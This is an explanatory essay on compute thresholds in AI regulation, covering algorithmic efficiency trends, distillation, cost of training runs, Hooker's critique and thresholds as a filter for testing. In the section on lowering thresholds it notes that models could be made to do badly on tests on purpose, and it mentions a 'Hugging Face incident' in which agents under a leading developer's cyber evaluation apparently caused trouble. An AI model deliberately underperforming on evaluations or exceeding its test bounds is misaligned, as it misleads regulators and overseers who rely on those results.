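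In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten asked which part of a verification system would fail first if dangerous models came to need less compute. They expected it to be the search for hidden sites. They thought inspectors could still control known sites, by shutting them down if necessary, and governments could still track new chips from the factory. Satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Reaching 10^26 FLOP within a year takes close to 10 megawatts, so satellites are barely adequate for the threshold suggested in the 2023 white paper and would miss many possible runs of 10^25 FLOP.

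### Who checks compute figures now

This research mostly concerns possible treaties. Under existing laws, a regulator would more likely start with a developer's own records, and even this checking is not well established. The American reporting duty ended when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The European Commission can now enforce the AI Act's duties, but it is unclear whether it has checked any developer's compute figure yet. Epoch AI's estimates cannot replace an audit, and they would probably omit a model that a company never announced.

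## When the same compute buys more capability

Even an accurate compute figure becomes a worse guide to capability over time. Researchers keep improving training methods, so developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of performance. Suppose a government sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP because it thinks only models above that level could help an amateur make a biological weapon. If better methods later make this possible with 10^25 FLOP, the law will miss models with the capability that worried the government.

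Anderljung and colleagues raised this objection to their own proposal. They wrote that the chance of a dangerous model below a fixed threshold would rise as algorithms improved. How soon this becomes a problem depends on the rate of improvement, which researchers often express as a halving time. If the compute needed for a capability halves every h months, then after m months

compute needed = original compute × 2^(−m/h)

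### How quickly requirements were falling

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) provided an early measurement from image recognition. The baseline was AlexNet, the 2012 program whose success set off the current interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1 percent of test images. Hernandez and Brown trained later designs, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each used to reach that accuracy. The best design of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, mainly because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the images. The compute needed to match AlexNet had therefore halved about every 16 months.

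The result depends on how much of AlexNet's training is counted. AlexNet was already within a fraction of a percentage point of its final accuracy after two-thirds of its training, and counting only that part would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found a larger problem: the measured rate can vary about tenfold with the accuracy chosen as the target. Better algorithms seem to matter little when the target is easy, because an old design can reach it with a little more compute, but the same design might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard target. They instead used published results to fit a formula relating accuracy to compute, the number of training images and the year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to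 25 months.

In late 2023, Bas reported a range of 5 to 13 months for language models, from a then-unpublished Epoch AI study. The study appeared the following March as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), *Algorithmic progress in language models*, with a central estimate of 8.4 months and an interval of 4.5 to 14.3. It uses 231 models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and an older collection of text called the Penn Treebank. The researchers took Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss, added a yearly improvement in how well models use their parameters and data, and found the rate that best fitted the data. They left out gains from post-training.

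Bas's range gives very different results for a threshold set in July 2023. By July 2026, 36 months later, a capability that had needed 10^26 FLOP would need

10^26 × 2^(−36/13) ≈ 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP at the slow end

10^26 × 2^(−36/5) ≈ 7 × 10^23 FLOP at the fast end

The first figure is still above the European threshold of 10^25, while the second is only about twice the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The published study's central estimate gives about 5 × 10^24.

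There are reasons to doubt this kind of extrapolation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated rates that imply a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but they never directly observed a gain that large. They also warned that their results did not show that very small models could match much larger ones.

To find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed individual improvements from small language models. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Most of the rest of the gain seemed to come from two changes that save more compute at larger scales: the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and Hoffmann and colleagues' advice on dividing compute between model size and training text. Extrapolated to about 10^22 FLOP, the results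 suggest a 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain might be only 20-fold.

This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters. But it gives a reason to expect a threshold set in 2023 to erode more slowly, because developers had already made both big changes by then and couldn't make them again. The threshold erodes through progress relative to the methods in use when the government set it, and Gundlach and colleagues show how much the starting point can affect measured progress. A series of ever larger models that use only some of their parameters for each token would appear to gain 63 percent in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs. The same models are always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so they make no progress by that measure.

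### Lowering the threshold

Anderljung and colleagues suggested that the compute threshold could fall automatically, using a formula based on new models' scores on standard tests. They compared this to American laws that adjust dollar amounts for inflation using a consumer price index.

Heim and Koessler considered a measure called effective compute, the compute a developer would have needed to reach a model's performance with older algorithms. They thought it could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance, but advised regulators not to use it yet. Researchers had not agreed on which tests to use, or on whether to test a model before or after fine-tuning. Developers could also make their models deliberately do badly on the tests, and outsiders might need confidential information to check the results.

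A government could avoid these problems by lowering the threshold on a fixed schedule, such as halving it every year. Developers could then plan ahead, but any error in the rate would accumulate. After three years, a threshold of 10^26 would fall to 1.25 × 10^25, which is slightly below the slow estimate for July 2026 but about 18 times the fast one.

Bas preferred to have a regulator revise the threshold periodically, and both the US executive order and the EU's AI Act provided for this. Heim and Koessler recommended considering a change at least every couple of months. Unlike a schedule, a regulator can take account of what models near the threshold turned out to be capable of. But the regulator has to act, and as of April 2026 the European Commission had not committed to doing so.

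Any lower threshold also covers more developers and is harder to enforce. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million in 2024. At the same price, 7 × 10^23 operations would cost about $500,000, which many start-ups could afford. Fewer than 60 H100 chips could complete the run within a year, too few to find by satellite. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, says that governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible if compute needs fell so far that a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

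Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, proposed a different kind of falling limit in TIME magazine in March 2023. He wanted a ceiling on the compute anyone could use to train a model, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and he wanted it lowered over the years to compensate for more efficient algorithms. Training above the ceiling would be banned, whereas Anderljung and colleagues' threshold only determines who has extra duties. The burden on small developers is a weaker objection to a ban, because a ban is meant to stop them too. But the ceiling would have to be low enough to account for the best algorithm anyone had, including secret ones. Gundlach and colleagues' results offer some support for the idea, because if the largest efficiency gains depend on scale, a ceiling on training runs would also slow the algorithmic progress that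 makes lowering it necessary.

### Whether the largest models stay ahead

Better algorithms also help the developers with the most compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, used this to argue that monitoring the largest training runs would remain worthwhile. They distinguished two effects, adapting an idea from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). The "access effect" makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more people can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because of better algorithms and cheaper chips. The "performance effect" improves the performance a given budget can achieve.

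Suppose a large company, a smaller company and an individual all train models, and none can yet produce a certain dangerous capability. Training becomes more efficient, and the large company's next model has the capability. After another improvement, the smaller company's model has it too, but by then the large company has a more advanced model. Eventually the individual can produce the original capability as well. Each new dangerous capability therefore appears first in the largest training runs, which a compute threshold can cover, and later in smaller ones.

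Governments could use the delay to prepare. The large company's model might, for example, find and fix software flaws before weaker models could exploit them. The delay depends on the halving time. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute needs a tenfold gain in efficiency, or about 3.3 halvings, to reach the leader's present level. At Bas's rates, that would take 17 to 43 months.

The example assumes that everyone spends a constant amount, gets new algorithms at the same time and uses only models they have trained themselves. Relaxing the first two assumptions strengthens the argument, because leading companies have raised their spending faster than others and keep many of their methods secret. Relaxing the third weakens it, because a company can publish its model's parameters, or thieves can steal them, and whoever gets them can use the model without waiting for better algorithms.

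Pilz and colleagues also noted that leaders lose their advantage when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so more compute adds almost nothing. Some dangerous skills may have a ceiling too. Once a model can guide a beginner through every step of making a weapon, a better model may not make the weapon much more dangerous. A better model may not be able to protect people from the weapon either, since some technologies favor attackers.

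The argument is persuasive about where new dangers will appear, but it narrows a threshold's purpose. A government would use the threshold to learn about each danger early, and would need other measures once smaller developers could reproduce that danger below it. Pilz and colleagues accepted this, writing that overseeing the largest developers would help with the most severe risks "at least for a time".

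### Pressure in the other direction

A threshold meant to catch new dangers should rise with the leading models. Heim and Koessler gave several other reasons to raise it. Governments regulate the most advanced models partly because they don't know what those models can do, so a regulator can exempt models that prove manageable. Cheaper chips also let smaller companies cross a fixed threshold, which increases the cost of regulation without making a model of that size more dangerous. Bas also wanted regulators to give models less priority as those models fell behind the best ones.

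For these reasons, Heim and Koessler treated the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a threshold might need to fall. If society became better at defending itself, the threshold could fall more slowly or even rise. One option they described was to set the threshold at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest existing model. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, that would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

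Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, thought that neither raising the threshold nor leaving it alone would work. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argued that a rising threshold would apply only to the largest companies, which already tested their models extensively, while smaller developers would soon reach the same capabilities without being covered. A threshold that stayed at 10^26 would eventually put much of the industry under government oversight, at great cost, even though advanced AI had done little obvious harm.

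Ball also objected that compute is an expense, so AI developers already want to get the same results with less of it, and a threshold gives them another reason to. By contrast, American banking law has stricter rules for larger banks, but banks generally want to grow anyway. He pointed to a model from the company Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about one-eighteenth as many parameters. Another company, Sakana AI, had merged existing models into a better one with very little additional compute.

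These examples are weaker than they look. A model with fewer parameters can still take a lot of compute if its developer trains it on more text, and the European rules count the compute used for any models that a developer merges. The wish to save money hasn't made the largest runs smaller either. They were still growing fivefold a year in November, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so companies evidently use greater efficiency to build better models.

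Ball's objection to a rising threshold is harder to answer. Like Pilz and colleagues, he expects smaller developers to catch up, and they differ mainly on how much a government gains from overseeing the leaders first. The Hugging Face incident, which happened during a cyber evaluation, suggests that even extensive testing by a leading company needs some oversight. Ball accepted that some oversight of frontier models could remain, in the form of reporting requirements.

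### Gains that a training count misses

Better prompts, tools and harnesses improve a model while adding little or nothing to its training compute. Bas wanted the initial threshold to be low enough to allow for such improvements after release. Heim and Koessler suggested a roughly tenfold safety margin to allow for better post-training methods. They expected these methods to keep improving, but not enough to replace several generations of growth in pre-training compute.

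Distillation can pass capability from a model trained with 10^26 FLOP to one trained with 10^24, and even the European rules don't count the larger model's training compute toward the smaller model's total. A threshold would still have covered the larger model, so this fits Pilz and colleagues' account of dangers that start in large runs and then spread. But they can spread faster than the halving times suggest, because the second developer can copy what the first model learned without finding a more efficient way to learn it from scratch.

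Developers and users can also increase inference compute, the compute a finished model uses to answer. Reasoning models do this by writing out many intermediate steps before they answer. On many tests, each doubling of the reasoning's length adds roughly the same number of points to the score. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that developers can cut inference compute by a factor of ten if they use 10 to 100 times more compute in training. In principle the trade also works in reverse. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP might match one trained with 10^26 or more if it used ten times as much compute for each answer. A count of training compute would not include that extra compute. However, the user has to pay for it on every task, so it is an expensive way to make a capability widely available.

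### Reasoning models and DeepSeek

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, OpenAI's progress came entirely from post-training, especially more reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching from conventional to reasoning models improved capability as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, although each answer cost much more.

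GPT-5 also outperformed GPT-4.5, which had taken more compute to train. Heim and Koessler had thought such a leap unlikely. If the newsletter is right, the threshold they recommended, based only on pre-training compute, could not have distinguished GPT-5 from GPT-4o. The European count includes reinforcement learning, so it would have been somewhat higher for GPT-5, though probably much less than ten times higher.

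DeepSeek, a Chinese company, provided a more direct test of the original objection. Ball had noted that US export controls gave Chinese companies an obvious reason to use compute efficiently. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of the outside estimate for GPT-4. DeepSeek reported a score of 88.5 percent on MMLU, a knowledge test, while OpenAI had reported 86.4 percent for GPT-4.

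If the two models are about equally capable, the compute needed for that level fell sixfold in the 21 months between their releases, halving about every eight months. That is close to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' central estimate. One pair of models and one test can't establish a rate, but the objection did come true in this case, because a threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers GPT-4 but not a model that matched it less than two years later.

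Recent estimates of the general rate vary even more than those of 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relies on a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement each year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold for modern models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the rate at several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more.

The highest estimate is about 60-fold a year, from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* by MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. For each of many capability levels on an index of test scores, the analysis finds the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them and fits a line to their compute over time. It then averages the slopes, using subjective weights. In a LessWrong discussion of the analysis, one commenter thought that 60-fold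 was too high, but that threefold was too low for developers who are catching up, because studies of pre-training leave out distillation and post-training.

The table applies some of these rates to a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP at the start.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly improvement | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 2 × 10^25 |
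| Gundlach and colleagues | Language model pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 1 × 10^25 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition, from 2012 | 2.5-fold | 6 × 10^24 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Language model pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 5 × 10^24 |
| *From AGI to ASI* | Modern AI models | 6-fold | 5 × 10^23 |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing language models | 60-fold | 5 × 10^20 |

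The last figure is over 600 times less compute than GPT-3 used, which is hard to believe for a model that would once have needed 10^26. MIRI's rate may be more accurate for the first months after a capability appears, when others can copy it with little compute, than for three years of progress.

Estimates of algorithmic progress that agree may still measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold a year. Two concern training and the third concerns the cost of running a model, where the essay attributes most of the improvement to distillation. The word "algorithmic" can also mislead. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the text and model designs of 2019 with those of 2025 in a small experiment and found that better text accounted for more of the improvement than better model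 designs.

A regulator needs to know how soon a developer below the threshold could reproduce a dangerous capability by any available means, including distillation and post-training. The pre-training studies don't cover all of these means, so they are likely to make the threshold look more durable than it is. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would match the leader's present model in about 15 months. If it improves 60-fold, the developer would need less than seven months, and a regulator that revised the threshold once a year would often be too late.

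## What a compute threshold covers and what it misses

In 2023, supporters of compute thresholds counted it as an advantage that a high threshold would spare small developers. Very large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold leaves out universities, most start-ups and most open projects, and applies to companies that can pay for lawyers and safety testers. A threshold low enough to keep up with better algorithms would burden small developers.

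### The argument from cost

Anderljung and colleagues suggested exempting every model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, an amount of compute they estimated would cost nearly $100 million or more. They expected models from small and academic developers to add very little to the overall risk. Toner and Fist found the idea appealing for the sake of competition. A rule that covers only models costing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars exempts small developers automatically, so a legislature doesn't have to define "small developer."

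The price of a training run also understates how much money its developer needs. Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that companies also spend on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. If the final run is less than half of the total, a company that spends $100 million on that run spends over $200 million on research computing.

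The covered companies could afford to comply, but Anderljung and colleagues worried that licences would concentrate power in the few companies that held them, and that those companies would use their expertise to influence the rules. A high threshold exempts small developers, but a start-up that grows will need its first licence just as it begins to compete with the leading companies.

Open projects below the threshold might also face requirements, because anyone can download an openly released model that is just below it and train the model past it. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggested some minimal requirements for releasing models trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, those requirements could apply from 10^24 FLOP, which cost about $1 million at their 2023 price.

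### How many models are above each line

Bas suggested starting at 10^24 FLOP. He counted about ten models above that threshold, from seven organizations, as of September 2024, evidently a slip for 2023. They ranged from Baidu's Ernie 3.0 Titan, just above the threshold, to GPT-4, the only one above 10^25. A threshold of 10^23 would have added about twenty more, including BLOOM, an open model whose developers, he thought, probably could not have afforded to meet the requirements.

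Those figures went out of date quickly because chips became cheaper while developers built larger models. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate, a training run that cost $100 million in 2023 would cost about $30 million three years later. The table applies this to each threshold. Its 2023 counts come from Bas, and its 2025 counts come from Epoch AI.

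| Training compute | Models above it, late 2023 | Models above it, mid-2025 | Computing cost, 2023 | Computing cost, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | About 30 | At least 324 | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | About 10 | No count | $1 million | $300,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1 | 33 | $10 million | $3 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 2 | $100 million | $30 million |

The cost argument still holds fairly well at 10^26 FLOP, since few universities can spend $30 million on one model. It is much weaker at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The 33 models above that threshold in 2025 came from a dozen developers, including the start-ups Mistral and Inflection and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models were also above it.

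Only two models on the 2025 list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26, and Epoch AI called the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. Grok 4 has since joined them. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. These figures count a model and its later fine-tuned versions as one and exclude models that companies never announce.

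It is hard to say whether the projection has come true, because developers disclose so little. The central projection assumes that the yearly number of notable new models grows by 18 percent, which looks doubtful because Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found fewer in 2025 than the year before. Over 90 percent of notable models now come from industry, so few academic developers are near these thresholds.

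The growing number of models above the threshold is a problem for the regulator as well as for developers. The people who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, had assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement among the *AI Act Documents*, they wrote that the 10^25 threshold may have suited a time when only a handful of models exceeded it. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were expected to exceed it within months.

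A threshold set relative to the largest training run would keep the number of covered models small. In Epoch AI's central projection, about 11 of the notable models released in 2030 will have used more than a tenth of the largest run's compute.

The leading companies are spending far more than it takes to reach the thresholds. According to Epoch AI's trend, the cost of the largest runs grows 3.5-fold a year, which would make them about 60 times as expensive as GPT-4 by mid-2026. A chart by Poleg, based on Epoch AI's estimates for individual models, shows only a tenfold increase, but it probably omits some of the most expensive recent models because it can include only those with a cost estimate. Either way, a developer just above 10^26 FLOP is no longer among the richest in the industry.

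### Harms from small models

A compute threshold would be a mistake if the models below it did most of the damage, even if it exempted every developer it should. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the May 2023 hearing by playing a recording of a voice clone, trained on his Senate speeches, reading remarks written by ChatGPT. In Hendrix's transcript, he then lists harms that people had already seen, including disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women and fraud by impersonation.

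None of these needs a model near the thresholds. Epoch AI looked for audio models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and found none, and it didn't identify any image generators above that level either. The developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 reported using less than 10^23 FLOP. Such models still produce convincing images. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in December 2026 that American adults correctly identified AI-generated images from recent models 54 percent of the time, close to chance, compared with 71 percent for images from early versions of Midjourney.

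Toner and Fist agreed that discrimination, disinformation and job losses do not come mainly from the most advanced systems, and warned that policymakers would neglect these problems if they looked only at the frontier. Anderljung and colleagues also said that governments should urgently address the risks of existing systems. They intended their own proposal to address severe risks from general-purpose models and to work alongside other laws.

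This reply works well for discrimination, since a landlord who uses a program to reject tenants can be held accountable under housing law whatever the program's size. It works less well for disinformation. The white paper included highly persuasive, individually tailored disinformation among its severe dangers, but a compute threshold would leave out smaller models that produce cruder material in large amounts.

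### Specialized models and biology

Some small models could also contribute to severe harm. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues used a drug-discovery system to search for the most toxic molecules it could find. According to the white paper, it proposed over 40,000, including known chemical weapons and new compounds that it predicted would be at least as deadly. Somebody would still have to make a compound and find out whether it works, but the system had completed part of the work of designing a weapon, and it was not a general-purpose model. Bas gave programs that find software flaws as another example of systems that need little compute but carry significant risks.

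Anderljung and colleagues knew about the drug study and deliberately excluded such models. Their rules were meant for models whose dangers the developer might not foresee. Somebody who builds a model to maximize toxicity intends the harm or can at least foresee it, so Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted laws should apply and any gaps in those laws should be fixed urgently. That reasoning fits a model built to design poisons better than it fits Urbina's, which was a legitimate research tool until somebody changed its objective.

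Bas proposed examining the data used to train such models. Developers would have to report the kind and size of their datasets, with details of any biological sequences or records of cyberattacks, and test the model for the relevant danger if the data passed some limit. He acknowledged that nobody can check a huge dataset quickly and that developers might be reluctant to share it.

The US executive order of October 2023 set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as protein sequences. Developers had to report these models if training used more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. The order needed the lower threshold to cover any of these models, since Epoch AI's 2025 search found no biological model above even 10^25 operations.

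The lower threshold did not work especially well. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, pointed out that one protein model, xTrimoPGLM, had already used six times that much compute. Many others were within a factor of ten of the threshold, and these models did not seem clearly more dangerous than earlier ones.

Developers could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total. Galactica-120B, a model trained on scientific material, could work with biological sequences but would probably not have counted as biological. Diluting the data requires extra compute, but this is not expensive at this scale. Doubling a run of 6 × 10^23 FLOP would have cost about $600,000 more at 2023 prices. A government could close this loophole by counting the compute spent on biological data, whatever its share.

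### Large models that may be harmless

A compute threshold also covers models that turn out not to be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues expected any definition to be over-inclusive, because nobody could tell in advance which large models would be dangerous. A model that supports many languages, for example, needs extra compute for each one. Hooker objected that a single threshold therefore penalizes developers who try to serve more of the world, even though supporting Swahili as well as English doesn't make a model more dangerous.

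A developer may also use a great deal of compute and gain little capability. According to Transformer, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than anyone had used before, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

The burden of covering a harmless model depends on what the rule requires. If a developer has to report and test a harmless $100 million model, it spends some time and a small fraction of the budget on doing so. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a regulator could classify a model as posing no severe risk after monitoring it for, say, 12 months without finding clear evidence of danger. If a developer needed a licence to train any model above the threshold, mistakenly covering a harmless one would be a much greater burden.

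### Regulating uses instead

At the hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery proposed rules for particular uses of AI. Companies would have to tell people when they are dealing with a machine and, for riskier uses, assess the effects on the public, including by testing for bias. A program that screens job applicants would face strict rules even if it ran on a laptop, while a huge model that recommends films might face hardly any.

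This approach is clearly better for harms that come from ordinary business decisions. It also deals with a basic weakness of compute thresholds, that the amount of damage depends on more than the model. A model is more dangerous with internet access, and a fault in it affects more people if it has a hundred million users. Bas considered adding both factors to the definition, but a developer knows them only after release.

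Rules for uses do less to prevent the dangers that led people to propose compute thresholds. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will not register it as a high-risk use. Such rules also would not have applied to the Hugging Face incident, which happened during a test, before any customer was involved. Anderljung and colleagues also gave a practical reason for starting with the model. Many companies build products on the same foundation model, and small ones can do so with more confidence if its developer has already dealt with the worst problems.

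A country can have both kinds of rule, and the arguments for each are mostly about different harms. The conflict is over resources, because a regulator with few technical staff cannot investigate everything.

### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker took up that point in a July 2024 essay. She was one of the white paper's 24 listed authors, though the paper stated that being listed did not mean agreeing with all of it. By then she led the research lab at Cohere, which develops language models and so had an interest in how governments defined which models to regulate. Cohere summarized her recommendations for policymakers in a primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*.

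Hooker concluded that compute thresholds, as governments had adopted them, were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She found that none of the policies justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another number. No model in use exceeded the American threshold at the time, and only a few exceeded the European one, so governments were preparing for dangers they expected from future models while existing models did harm. She wrote that larger models produce more toxic text and leak more memorized personal data, but that this happens far below either threshold. She wanted governments to say which future risks they had in mind, so that scientists could examine the case and citizens could judge whether the risks justified the spending.

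The scaling evidence of 2023 supports her complaint about the numbers. The complaint that the thresholds covered almost nothing is weaker. A rule meant to take effect before dangerous models exist will cover few or no models at first, and by mid-2025 dozens had passed the European threshold.

Hooker also argued that a model's size was becoming a worse guide to its performance. On a public ranking of downloadable language models, the best score for models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

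Parameter counts exaggerate the difference, though. Falcon has over 22 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B, but according to estimates from Bas and Epoch AI, it took only about four times as much compute, because Meta trained Llama-3 8B on far more text. The example supports Hooker's general point, but it shows little about models close to the thresholds, because neither model came near 10^25 FLOP.

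Hooker also argued that most of the gain from making a model much larger comes from learning rare patterns. Developers train a model to reduce its average error, so it learns common patterns early and needs much more training or capacity to learn rare ones. She considered this inefficient and expected a new design to change the relationship between compute and performance, as earlier designs had.

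Until that happens, her account gives some support to compute thresholds. Detailed knowledge about making a pathogen is presumably rare in training text, so larger models should be more likely to have it. But she also pointed out that a user can supply a small model with knowledge it lacks by giving it access to a search engine or pasting whole books of specialized material into its prompt.

She had a similar objection to judging models one at a time. Many products pass work through several models in sequence, or combine the answers of models that were trained separately. Each model may be well below the threshold while the whole system is more capable than any of them. The compute count also doesn't reflect safety training. If two developers use the same amount of compute and only one trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, both models still fall on the same side of the threshold.

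That last objection is less persuasive than the others. A safety rule usually applies to a hazardous activity whether or not the people doing it are careful, because the regulator wants to check that they are. Someone who steals a model's parameters may also be able to train the refusals away.

Hooker proposed a threshold that would adjust automatically every year to cover the top 5 to 10 percent of models, ranked by an index of risk. The index could still include compute, measured by a clearer standard, along with a measure of general performance and tests for the dangers that worried the government. Regulators would rank biological models and general-purpose models separately. She cited the EU's poverty line, which is 60 percent of the median income and so moves as incomes change. She thought fixed limits work better for quantities that hardly change, such as birth weight.

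Her scheme would give a regulator a predictable amount of work, which a fixed threshold does not. Epoch AI's trend implied about 88 notable new models in 2025, so the top 5 to 10 percent would be between four and nine. But that number depends heavily on which models are ranked. If developers had to report every fine-tuned version, the top tenth could include hundreds. The riskiest tenth may also be harmless in one year and leave out dangerous models in another. And because the index includes test results, a developer could not tell from it before training whether a model would be covered.

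Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends compute thresholds on narrower grounds. It accepts that small models sometimes outperform larger ones, but says that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers should appear in those models first. GPT-5 is an exception, but the claim has held up better as a way to identify which companies build the most capable models.

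### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

The best way to test the dispute would be to sort serious incidents by the training compute of the models involved. No public record seems to do this, and one would be difficult to compile. Stanford HAI notes that the most capable systems are also the least transparent. Their developers increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes, which outsiders need to calculate training compute.

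Supporters of compute thresholds expected new dangers to appear at leading developers, and the Hugging Face incident involved agents that one of those developers was testing. The strongest results in cyber tests have also come from leading companies. Without compute figures, though, this evidence can link the dangers only to a kind of developer, not to a particular number of training operations.

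Cyberattack skills do not stay with those companies for long. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models on its index of cyber capability. That model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, may well be above the European threshold, since Epoch AI estimated that the earlier GLM-4-Plus was trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A compute threshold can therefore cover a model that any attacker with enough hardware can still run.

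After Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, one of its leading models, the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident did not detectably rise, according to polls that Epoch AI and the survey company Ipsos conducted in June and September 2026. The polls cover only a few months and leave out attacks on companies and governments. They would also be unlikely to detect a single catastrophic attack, the kind of harm that compute thresholds are meant to help prevent.

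## Using compute as a first filter

Many objections to compute thresholds assume that crossing one brings heavy duties, such as needing a licence. These objections are weaker if a developer above the threshold only has to report and test its model, and the test results determine what else it must do. Many supporters of compute thresholds favoured this approach, and some critics came close to it. Dean Ball could accept reporting requirements for frontier models, and Sara Hooker kept compute as one part of her risk index.

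Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that the cost of a duty should depend on how well the measure that triggers it tracks risk. They considered compute a crude sign of danger but cheap to check, so it should trigger cheap duties that a regulator can later lift. Capability tests cost more but are a better sign of danger, so they can justify expensive and lasting duties. They thought a compute threshold would let the government see what companies are building and make companies spend enough on understanding the risks. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a law journal, describes the threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and adds that a law needs some way to update the threshold.

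Other areas of regulation already use a simple measure to decide what needs closer assessment. When the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risks, it first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a fuller assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. A platform with 46 million users isn't necessarily more dangerous than one with 44 million, but regulators need a rule for which platforms must carry out an assessment.

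Heim and Koessler made an exception for a few precautions, such as protecting a model against theft, that have to start before test results are available. A company could drop these precautions if its model turned out to be harmless. Heim and Koessler also accepted stricter duties when a threshold was high enough to affect only a few rich companies.

### False alarms and missed models

Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, 30 of them above a compute threshold. Five of the 1,000 are dangerous, and four of those are above the threshold. If the law banned every model above it, 26 harmless models would be lost. If it only requires tests, the developers of those 26 pay for the tests and carry on. But nobody tests the dangerous model below the threshold, and better tests do not help:

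share of dangerous models found = share above the threshold × share the tests detect

If the tests detect 90 percent of the dangerous models they are used on, the rule finds 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, of all dangerous models. Perfect tests would raise this only to 80 percent. To exceed that, the government has to lower the threshold or find another way to cover models below it.

The filter therefore deals well with Hooker's complaint about models that support many languages, because developers who use more compute for this purpose only have to show some test results. It doesn't solve the problems of more efficient algorithms, distillation or small specialized models, because in each case there are dangerous models that the filter never selects.

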